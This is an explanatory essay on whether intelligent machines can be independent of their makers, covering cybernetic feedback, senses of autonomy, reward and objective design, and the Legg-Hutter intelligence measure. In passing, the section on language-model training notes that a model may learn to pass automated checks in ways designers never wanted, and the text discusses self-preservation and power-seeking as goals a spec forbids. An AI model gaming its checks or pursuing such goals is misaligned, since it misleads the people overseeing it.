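# Can intelligent machines be independent of people? Purpose, environment and the sources of machine goals

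## The argument that intelligent machines depend on people

Philosophers and engineers have argued since the early days of computing about whether an intelligent machine could be independent of the people who build it. "Machine" here covers anything from a thermostat to a robot or a large AI system, and "independent" has several meanings, which makes the question harder to answer. One long-standing answer is that it could not, because a machine is only ever good at something, people decide what that something is, and so the machine remains a means to what people want.

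Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed a version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He said the man in the street believes that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, so a man-made machine must stay subject to man. Wiener thought people should reject this view entirely. His main example was a checkers program that reviewed its past games, adjusted the weight it gave to various features of a position, and could outplay its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

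Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote IBM's checkers program, answered him in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down.

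Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things. Wiener worried about control, because a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing. Samuel was talking about where a machine's aims come from. A program can beat its author at checkers and still be playing only because its author wanted it to.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the case for dependence runs like this:

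1. Intelligence is success relative to a purpose.
2. A machine's purposes come from the people who make and use it.
3. What has only received purposes cannot act independently of those who gave them.

Therefore, intelligent machines cannot be independent of their human context.

"Human context" means everything people supply to a machine: its goals, the environment and data it works with, the standard by which they judge it, and its upkeep. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, comes close to asserting the whole argument, at least for machines that are tools. He thinks it is imprecise to say that such a machine "has" goals, and that both the goals and the intelligence are the programmer's.

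The link between intelligence and purpose has wide support, even among people who otherwise disagree. Bruiger cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition as common ground in AI. They define intelligence as a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", as Matuschak records in *Rich Sutton*, his notes on the reinforcement-learning researcher. The cyberneticist Ashby went further in *What is an intelligent machine?*, treating goal-seeking processes as the intelligent ones par excellence and distinguishing them from processes that are neither intelligent nor stupid.

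*Living Together* (2017) treats intelligence as a property of single actions. For example, someone who wants to fetch a ball acts more intelligently by taking the direct route, because it uses less energy. This judgment depends on the goal and the setting, so a person out for exercise has no reason to prefer the shorter route.

If this is right, nobody can call a machine intelligent without some purpose to measure it against. The next step is that people supply this purpose. That is hard to dispute for ordinary artefacts, since somebody built them for a reason. Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on the last premise, and in particular on the words "only" and "independently".

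### A greenhouse controller

For example, a greenhouse owner who grows tomatoes wants the air inside at 22 °C, so she installs a controller. A sensor reads the temperature, and a circuit compares the reading with 22 °C. The controller turns on a heater if the air is too cold and opens the roof vents if it is too warm. This cycle repeats day and night.

The controller has a *goal*, meaning a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across changes in circumstances. Frost, a hot afternoon or a door left ajar will move the temperature away from its target, and the controller will bring it back. Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow described this pattern in 1943 as negative feedback, in which a system corrects itself according to its distance from a target. According to abstractmachine, a website that discusses their paper, they contrasted such systems with a clock.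 A clock is designed to indicate the time, but it does not adjust itself towards anything, so a clock that runs slow will continue to do so.

The three authors therefore classed the clock as purposeless, which sounds odd because a clock is plainly for something. The oddity disappears if "purpose" has the broader meaning of what something acts or exists for. In that sense a clock has a purpose but no goal, while the greenhouse controller has both.

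Philosophers also divide purposes by where they come from. A fork's purpose of holding food is *extrinsic* because it comes from the people who make and use forks. Without people, a fork would be just a bent piece of metal. Aristotle held that an acorn has an *intrinsic* purpose, one it has on its own account, which is to become a full-grown oak whatever anyone may want from oaks. Philosophers disagree about whether nature contains any such purposes, and from the seventeenth century onwards many scientists and philosophers tried to do without them. The controller seems to belong with the fork, since it exists for the sake of tomatoes that it will never detect.

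A *final* goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is one that it pursues because it helps with another. The owner wants 22 °C to grow tomatoes, and perhaps wants the tomatoes for an income. The controller opens the vents to reach 22 °C, but has no record of any further goal that this temperature serves. The same temperature is therefore an instrumental goal for the owner and a final one for the controller, in so far as the controller has final goals at all. A more advanced controller might learn to start heating an hour before dawn, which would be an instrumental goal that nobody wrote down, or what Samuel would have called a subsidiary intention.

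Some readers will object to saying that a circuit and a heater have a goal. Matuschak's notes describe an answer that Sutton takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer, and it makes sense to say a system has a goal when doing so is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Even simple systems can meet this standard, and the controller does, but this does not settle whose purpose the goal serves.

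The example also shows that how intelligent a machine seems depends on the purpose it is judged against. A controller that held the air at exactly 40 °C would be useless for growing tomatoes, but someone drying herbs might think it excellent.

### What "autonomous" can mean

People who say that a machine is "autonomous" may have any of three kinds of independence in mind.

*Operational independence*, the usual sense of independence in engineering, means carrying out a task without human intervention while the task runs. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems, use the word "autonomy", and found no agreed definition. Some robot designers require that a machine work without intervention, supervision or instruction, while others have applied the label even to a remote-controlled Mars vehicle.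 Froese and colleagues remark that many artificial agents, and all organisms, meet the engineering requirements almost trivially. The greenhouse controller certainly meets them, since it runs while its owner sleeps.

A system has *independence of purpose* if it acts on goals that are its own and not merely those of its makers or users. The controller looks much less independent in this sense. It has no preference between temperatures, so if the owner turns the dial from 22 to 18, it will hold 18 as steadily as it held 22.

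Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses later. They accept that a thermostat meets this definition. They also agree that animals evolve their drives while designers build them into robots and software, but they don't think this origin matters to autonomy. Their most extreme case is an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells him. Consulting George and obeying him both count as autonomous acts, because the agent's own drive moves him to each. Here "own" means only that the drive sits in the agent and selects its actions. Anyone who wants to show that received purposes rule out independence needs to define a more demanding sense of the word.

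Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts the engineer's idea of autonomy with Immanuel Kant's. For Kant, autonomy means giving oneself the law, which is close to the literal meaning of the Greek roots, *auto* (by oneself) and *nomos* (law). Engineers normally assume that the machine has a fixed goal and ask whether it can find the right actions unaided. A self-driving car has to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, and an autonomous weapon has to neutralise all enemy combatants in its area and nobody else. Both choose their actions in surroundings that no one has prepared for them, which is a real advance on a robot on an assembly line, but neither chooses its own goal. An agent with Kant's sort of autonomy would settle on its own project, such as the pursuit of knowledge or of justice. An agent whose goal someone else has permanently fixed lacks this autonomy,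 however well it chooses its actions.

Artificial-life researchers differ on whether an autonomous agent must set its own goals. Froese and colleagues quote one author who says an autonomous agent may satisfy "internal or external goals", and others who expect autonomous systems to devise their own. Froese and colleagues advise treating most such talk of goals and agendas as loose metaphor.

*Material independence* is obtaining energy, repair and replacement without people. The controller has none of it, because it runs on mains electricity and somebody has to buy a new sensor when the old one fails. One well-known use of "autonomous" in robotics is close to this sense. It refers to robots that carry their power supply and computing on board, although a person may still have to change the battery. A much stricter use, from theoretical biology of the 1970s, applies to systems that show *autopoiesis*,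 which means that they continuously produce the parts and boundary that make them up, as a living cell does. Froese and colleagues point out that all the robots of 2007 failed this standard, because running a robot neither creates nor maintains it. Autopoiesis is a stricter requirement than material independence, since a solar-powered machine that other machines repaired could manage without people and still not produce itself.

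Something can have one of these kinds of independence without having the others. A patient in intensive care relies on other people and their equipment for every breath, yet her purposes may be entirely her own. Engineers might one day give the greenhouse controller solar panels and a way to replace its own parts, but it would still hold 22 °C because its owner once chose that number. Except for autopoiesis, which is all or nothing on the classic account, each kind is also a matter of degree. A machine that can run unattended for a whole season is more independent than one that can do so for only a night.

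The conclusion that intelligent machines cannot be independent of their human context has to be judged separately for each meaning of "independent". If the word means operational independence, the conclusion is already false, since even a cheap controller can operate independently. If it means material independence, the premises do not support the conclusion, because they concern purposes, and whether machines could keep themselves going is a separate question about energy and factories. The argument is substantive when the word means independence of purpose. Even in that sense, the conclusion does not imply that machines will stay under control or will always need people to run them, though a reader who accepts it can easily assume either.

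### Who accepts the conclusion

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defends something close to the full conclusion, arguing that AI systems can pursue and even set goals, but only as sub-goals of ones that people fixed through the design. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, similarly treats AI as an extension of human agency. Bruiger accepts the argument for tools, but holds that a machine that produced and maintained itself as an organism does would have goals of its own. An earlier essay, *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018), puts neural networks, whose workings their programmers can no longer trace, in an ambiguous zone between a controllable tool and an agent.

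Critics dispute different parts of the argument. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the tie between intelligence and purpose, and proposes a measure that needs no observer, externally defined reward or specified environment. But its framework still defines correctness by comparing a system's state with a goal, so it does not fully separate intelligence from purpose. Totschnig disputes the claim that a machine's purposes must come from people, arguing that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might come to change its final goal. What Franklin and Graesser say about the agent who obeys George implies that received purposes do not prevent independent action.

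*Extended Intelligence* (2022) raises a different doubt. It accepts that an artificial agent is intelligent only together with its context, including the culture and environment around it, but says the same of human beings. Ashby similarly argued that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. If they are right, machines do depend on their context, but this does not distinguish them from people.

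Wiener objected to the comfort people drew from the argument. He compared the intelligent machine to a clever slave whose master wants him to be both able and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The checkers program he discussed had never chosen to play checkers, but he thought it had still escaped its maker's full control.

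## How designers give a machine a purpose

Samuel's checkers program played to win because Samuel built it that way. The second premise of the argument for dependence generalises from such cases to the claim that a machine's purposes come from the people who make and use it. People give machines purposes in very different ways, and they leave very different shares of the work to the machine. A person may write down every step, or may type one sentence and leave the machine to work out even what the sentence means.

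### Fixed programs and set-points

The simplest method is a fixed program. Suppose the greenhouse owner puts her heater on a timer that runs it from four to six every morning. She has chosen the action and the hours herself, judging that mornings are cold at this time of year. The heater still runs on a mild morning, when the air is already warm. Like a clock, the timer has a purpose but no goal, because its behaviour does not depend on the temperature.

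A set-point with feedback leaves more for the machine to determine. The owner supplies a target temperature, a sensor and some means of warming or cooling the air, and the controller calculates how much heat to give and when. Suppose the target is 22 °C and the sensor reads 18 °C. The circuit subtracts the reading from the target to get an error of 4 degrees, and turns on the heater in proportion to that error. Ten minutes later the air has reached 20 °C. The error is now 2 degrees, so the circuit halves the heat. The air then rises to 21 °C, the error falls to 1 degree, and the process continues. Engineers call this feedback *negative* because each correction opposes the error that produced it.

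The arithmetic also shows how feedback can fail. If each cycle changes the temperature by *k* times the error, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one, so the error dies away only if *k* is between 0 and 2. In the example *k* is 0.5 (ignoring heat lost through the glass), so the error halves each time. If *k* were 2.5, the heater would push the air from 18 to 28 °C, the vents would then bring it down to 13 °C, and each error would be one and a half times as large as the last.

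Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, described the same failure in a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots it. They thought the machine's movements looked strikingly like those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. The patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

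### Feedback as a definition of purpose

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The device was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper had a more philosophical aim, to make purpose a respectable idea in science again. According to the paper, scientists had dropped teleology, or explanation by purposes, mainly because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. The paper proposes studying only an object's behaviour, meaning what goes into it, what comes out and how the two are related, and leaving aside how it works inside.

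"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a roulette wheel does not, nor does a gun, since someone can fire a gun at random. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is continuously controlled by the remaining error relative to the goal. Some purposeful acts are too quick for such control. A snake's strike at a frog, for example, is probably over before any signal from the frog could alter it. Other acts combine feedback with prediction, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse is going to be.

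This deals with the worry about backward causes. The heater runs at dawn because of the present gap between the reading and the setting, not because of the future temperature of 22 °C. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with explaining the "hitherto mysterious world of purposes, goals, and teleology" in terms of feedback and control.

The critics mostly objected to the further claim that machines like the torpedo are "intrinsically purposeful". Rosenblueth and colleagues meant that reaching a goal is part of how such a machine operates, which is not true of a gun. Philosophers use "intrinsic purpose" in a much stronger sense, and the wording makes it easy to read the claim that way.

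The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions one at a time. He noted, for instance, that under them a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it move. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a study of purpose in biology, recounts his two most awkward cases. If someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel, it tends to stop in the same place. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands have reached a definite correlation with an event. By the 1943 definition, both the wheel and the clock seem to have become purposeful. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly referring to human purposes, and in a second paper he explained purpose through an agent's desires and beliefs.

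In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. They held that a purpose must be recognisable from the act, without speculation about the structure or nature of whatever performs it. They also accepted one of his examples and, as Nahas notes, widened the class of purposeful behaviour to include passive cases such as a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel.

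Anyone can tell a stopped clock from a greenhouse temperature controller by disturbing them. If someone pushes the clock's hands to three, they stay there, but if someone leaves the greenhouse door open, the controller brings the temperature back to 22 °C. A weighted roulette wheel is a harder case because it also swings back after a nudge. However, the controller measures an error and uses a power supply to reduce it, while the wheel only uses up the energy of the push. An observer may choose whether to describe the controller in terms of goals, but the temperature it returns to doesn't depend on that choice.

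This doesn't answer an objection from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published a critique of cybernetics in 1953. In Nahas's account, Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing "serving a purpose" with "carrying out" a purpose. A torpedo serves a navy's purpose of sinking ships, but it doesn't follow that the torpedo itself has that purpose. William James had earlier made a similar distinction about the mind, which he said "not only serves a final purpose, but brings a final purpose".

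A defender of the feedback account can reply that the torpedo would still turn towards the ship if the navy had ceased to exist, so the goal directs the machine's behaviour wherever it came from. Jonas could accept this and still object that the sinking matters to the navy but not to the torpedo, a difference that a description of inputs and outputs cannot capture. Nahas adds that an artefact's purpose depends on some agent who already has purposes. If every purpose came from outside, as the torpedo's does, no agent would have a purpose to give. Jonas thought living things were such agents, but someone who doubts that can still accept his point about the torpedo.

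### A machine that finds its own means

The greenhouse controller cannot correct its own faults. If an electrician swaps the wiring of the heater and vents, the controller will open the vents when the air is cold and keep making the greenhouse colder for as long as it runs. In 1947 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this sort of mistake. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro describes it as four interconnected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents in which the whole machine would resist outside disturbances.

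Each unit had a pivoted magnet, whose position controlled the current that the unit sent to the others. Moving one magnet therefore moved the other three, which in turn affected the first. The strength and direction of the connections determined whether a small push died away or grew until the magnets reached the ends of their range.

Ashby used the term *essential variables* for quantities that a system must keep within limits to survive, such as an animal's body temperature. In the homeostat, these were the positions of four magnets, one in each unit. When a magnet strayed outside its limits, a switch in its unit stepped to a new position and changed the unit's connections to values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If this didn't help, the switch stepped again. Once all four magnets stayed within their limits, the switching stopped and the machine kept its current wiring.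 With 25 positions on each of four switches, the machine had 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand and watch the magnets swing out of range, then settle under a new arrangement that he had not chosen.

The homeostat finds its own means, since Ashby would have had to inspect the switches to learn which wiring it had found. But he set the limits, he decided that crossing them would trigger a change, and he supplied the stock of wirings. If he had set different limits, the machine would have searched for a way to stay within those.

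Asaro says the homeostat's model of goal-directed search became central to AI. But random search is slow, and a machine with hundreds of units might never find a stable arrangement. The homeostat also stops at the first acceptable arrangement, because it has no way to rank one above another.

### Scores, rewards and instructions

An *objective function* provides that ranking. It is a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine searches for the highest score. The greenhouse owner might define the score as income from tomatoes minus the cost of fuel, and give a computer a model of how tomatoes grow at different temperatures. The computer compares possible heating schedules and might settle on 17 °C at night and 24 °C in the afternoon. It now chooses the temperatures instead of the owner, but she still supplies the scoring rule, the growth model and the list of settings it may adjust.

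A machine built to maximize a score does not account for anything its designer forgot to include in that score. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. An enormous stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener had the same fear about machines that learn to direct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, such a machine could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

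A designer can also train a machine with *reward*, a number that the machine receives after it acts. A learning controller could try different settings, receive a number each evening that rates the state of the plants, and change internally so that actions leading to higher numbers become more likely. The owner doesn't need a model of tomato growth, or even a clear idea of what good growth is, as long as she or an instrument can recognise it. The machine learns which conditions matter and what to do in each. After training, it may receive no more rewards. It then acts on the tendencies that training left, which may not match what the designer meant to encourage.

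The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued in 1918 that purpose in the full sense requires learning. As Nahas explains, Perry thought that a thermostat's adjustments produce a constant result, but that it means nothing to say they occur *in order to* produce it. When an animal learns by trial and error, however, one tendency keeps it trying different actions and determines what counts as success. If the animal keeps an action because it succeeded, that action is a means to an end.

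A machine that learns from reward fits Perry's description quite well, and the homeostat fits part of it. But the designers decide what earns the reward, so they supply the tendency that defines success. Perry's test can therefore show that a machine has means and ends, but not that the ends are its own.

A written instruction to a language model, a system trained to produce text, can leave more undecided than any of the other methods, even though a person is again telling the machine what to do, as with a fixed program. "Keep the tomatoes healthy and go easy on the gas" gives no temperature, schedule or rule for trading plant health against fuel. A model in charge of the heater has to work out what the owner wants as well as how to achieve it. It also has to settle points she never considered, such as whether it may order a new sensor.

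### Whether anything comes out that was not put in

Many people have doubted that leaving more to the machine makes any difference in principle. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

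In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He thought the remark was reasonable given the machines she knew about, but that it did not show that no machine could ever think for itself. He then answered two stronger versions of it. The first is that machines never do anything really new, and Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from what they were taught. The second is that machines never surprise us. Turing said they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

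Turing also proposed educating a machine like a child, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

Ten years later, Wiener and Samuel debated many of the same questions in *Science*, but with a working program to argue about. Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Samuel insisted that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. According to Today in Science History, he said that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

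Samuel knew what his program had learned and what he had supplied. The program adjusted its weights, stored past games, and changed its play when it reached a position from which it had previously lost. But Samuel kept the weight for the balance of pieces between the two sides fixed. Without a fixed weight like this, the program might have learned a consistent way of scoring positions that had nothing to do with winning.

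The saying that nothing comes out which was not put in conflates unforeseen behaviour with unsupplied purpose. Behaviour is unforeseen if the makers did not predict it before the machine ran. A purpose is unsupplied if the machine's behaviour tends towards something that nobody gave it as a goal and that does not help it reach a goal somebody did give it. Turing's surprises, the checkers program's weights, the homeostat's final wiring and the unsalable bottles were all unforeseen, and all served purposes that people had supplied. These cases refute the claim that machines do only what their makers foresee, but they are not evidence that a machine has ever acquired a purpose nobody gave it.

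Samuel goes too far, though, in saying that the machine's intentions *are* the programmer's. The owner of the bottle factory intended to make money, but the machine's goal was to make bottles, because its program specified that goal. People gave the machine its goal, but it was not what they wanted. Wiener recognized this difference and warned that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

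The other difficulty is that Samuel's term "derived" is ambiguous. If a derived intention is a means to what the programmer specified, his claim could be disproved by a machine with a goal that served no such end. Goals that differ from the training objective may be examples. If "derived" only means that the goal resulted from rules a programmer wrote, no programmed machine could be a counterexample, but the claim tells us much less about purpose. A person's aims result from genes and an upbringing she did not choose, and we don't usually conclude that they belong to her parents. Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will also leaves out a view held by many philosophers, that human actions have physical causes and people still have wills.

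Samuel (1981) kept to his position, endorsing the view in Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity in material form, not of "an independent will and purpose". He called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and largely unjustified. But those fears were about control, and did not depend on machines having independent purposes.

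### The layers of objectives in a language model

Samuel could speak of "the programmer" because he had written the checkers program himself. A current language model has no single programmer. Its developers build its objectives in layers, and different people supply each layer.

Training begins with prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or parts of words, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the one that came next. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39, and at 0.5 it is about 0.69. Engineers supply this rule and choose the text. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar, facts and styles of argument, much of which the writers of the text supplied, mostly without meaning to. Prediction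 alone does not train the model to favor one party over another, since it can continue a letter of complaint as readily as the company's reply.

Later training gives the model a more definite character. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, outlines the process. After the initial training on prediction, Anthropic trains the network on documents about Claude and on examples of an AI behaving well. It also uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to improve the model's performance on tasks and strengthen the character the company wants.

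The rewards can come from preferences or from checked tasks. With preferences, people or another AI system compare answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The judges can supply a standard this way even if they could not write it down. With checked tasks, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This standard is explicit, but it covers only what the program checks, so a model may learn to pass the checks in a way the designers never wanted. Wiener's example of the bottles illustrates the same problem.

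These training scores are usually no longer used once the model is finished, and people give it new purposes through written instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 versions rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers who build products with the model, and generally rank developers' instructions above users'. For example, if a seed company sets up an assistant to discuss only gardening and a customer asks it for help with a tax return, the assistant should keep to gardening.

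The Model Spec also says that a model should pursue only goals that follow from these instructions and from the document itself. It forbids a model from pursuing ends such as self-preservation or gaining power for their own sake. This resembles Samuel's view that a machine's intentions all derive from its programmer's. But Samuel thought this was true of every machine, whereas OpenAI makes it a rule, which would be unnecessary if no model could break it. Anthropic's constitution instead expresses the hope that Claude will come to hold as its own the values the document describes. Both documents describe what a company wants from its models, which training may not fully achieve.

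## How ability depends on the environment and data people supply

People supply a machine's environment and data as well as its goals. The greenhouse controller needs a greenhouse, a working heater and a sensor that somebody mounted out of direct sunlight. A language model needs an enormous amount of text that people wrote. If ability depends on supplies like these, a machine may depend on people for both its competence and its purposes, and the case for dependence becomes stronger.

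In an everyday sense, ability depends on surroundings. If the ball in *Living Together* lands in an angry neighbour's garden, the direct route may no longer be the intelligent one, even though the goal is the same.

In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) makes this dependence part of a formal test. One system can replace another if, in a given context, it succeeds on every input where the other succeeds. The greenhouse controller can replace a gardener who opens the vents by hand if success means keeping the air close to 22 °C, but not if it includes noticing mildew on the leaves. We can't say which is more able until someone states the context and the criterion.

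This doesn't show that the context has to come from people. The best-known formal definition of intelligence shows exactly where intelligence depends on the context.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as success across many environments. They drew this definition from ones psychologists had proposed, then expressed it mathematically. In their model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

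In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

An agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
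- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- Σ means that the formula adds up results over all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
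- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the definition seriously but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for it.

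On this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter suspect people might not do especially well either, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. They offer the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

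The formula has no separate symbol for a goal, because the reward is part of μ. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so testing the agent on a different goal requires writing a different environment. The agent therefore gets its goal from outside, which seems to agree with the argument for dependence, but "outside" here only means from the environment. The mathematics would be the same whether or not a programmer had written the rule that gives out rewards.

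Legg and Hutter also allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Their definition therefore gives only qualified support to the premise that intelligence is success relative to a purpose, since we may need a purpose to detect intelligence even if intelligence doesn't consist in serving one.

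### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 earns 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. Agent 2 earns 0.6 in A and 0.1 in B. If K(A) is 1 and K(B) is 3, then A has a weight of 1/2 and B has a weight of 1/8. Agent 1 scores 0.1 + 0.1125 = 0.2125, and agent 2 scores 0.3 + 0.0125 = 0.3125, so agent 2 is more intelligent.

Swapping the two complexities gives agent 1 a score of 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475 and agent 2 a score of 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125. This reverses their ranking, although both agents behave as before.

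The complexities can change like this because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, a universal computer whose programs determine K. They argued that the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, whatever the environment.

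That is true of K, but the formula uses K as an exponent, so adding a fixed number of bits to K changes the weight by a fixed factor. In the example, each complexity changed by only two bits, which multiplied or divided the weights by four. A difference of 30 bits would change a weight by a factor of about a billion.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how serious this problem is for AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They showed that any such agent scores close to zero when the measure uses a certain other machine. To find that machine, they take AIXI's first action and construct an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward. They then choose a machine that gives this environment, say,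 99% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, the same method yields a reference machine that ranks it close to the top. Hutter, who helped to invent the measure, concluded with Leike that it is "entirely subjective".

They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs translate to and from a standard machine using few extra bits would still leave people to choose the standard, and it wouldn't rule out strange behaviour. On one of their machines, AIXI follows an arbitrary policy as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than a thousandth of the possible reward. That machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the programs of an ordinary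 one.

People choose the reference machine, so the ranking depends on people, but that choice doesn't affect how well an agent performs in each environment. Officials could change the winner of a decathlon by giving more points for the javelin, without changing how far anyone threw. Similarly, agent 1 earns 0.9 in environment B whatever weight B has. Bruiger objects that measured intelligence can be no more general than the tests, and that a universal intelligence would require a universal environment, free of all particulars. This is a good reason to doubt that one number can rank every possible agent, but it doesn't show that an agent's success in a particular environment depends on human judgment.

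### Chollet's argument from situation and civilisation

Generality also has a practical drawback. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), AIXI would do worse on Earth than agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about our environment. For example, it would be a worse driver than Google's self-driving system, even though it would outperform that system in environments that have nothing to do with roads.

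François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a much broader argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than people could redesign itself repeatedly until it far surpassed them. He thought this idea treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow independently of its situation.

Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. Humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and he doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body.

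He also thought that much of intelligence comes from upbringing. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later, though he admitted that the evidence is scarce. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, and individual brains are modules in that larger system. He expected AI systems to be modules too. Civilisation as a whole might produce a superhuman AI, but no single AI could produce a better one, just as no single person could.

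If this is right, an AI system's ability would come from civilisation in much the way a person's does, and it would be hard to imagine a machine becoming more and more capable on its own. It wouldn't follow that people must always control AI systems, or even that these systems must always need people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that problem-solving depends on an environment, and said that neither he nor any other major technical writer on the subject had claimed otherwise. But he denied that this dependence puts a low limit on how general or powerful an intelligence can be.

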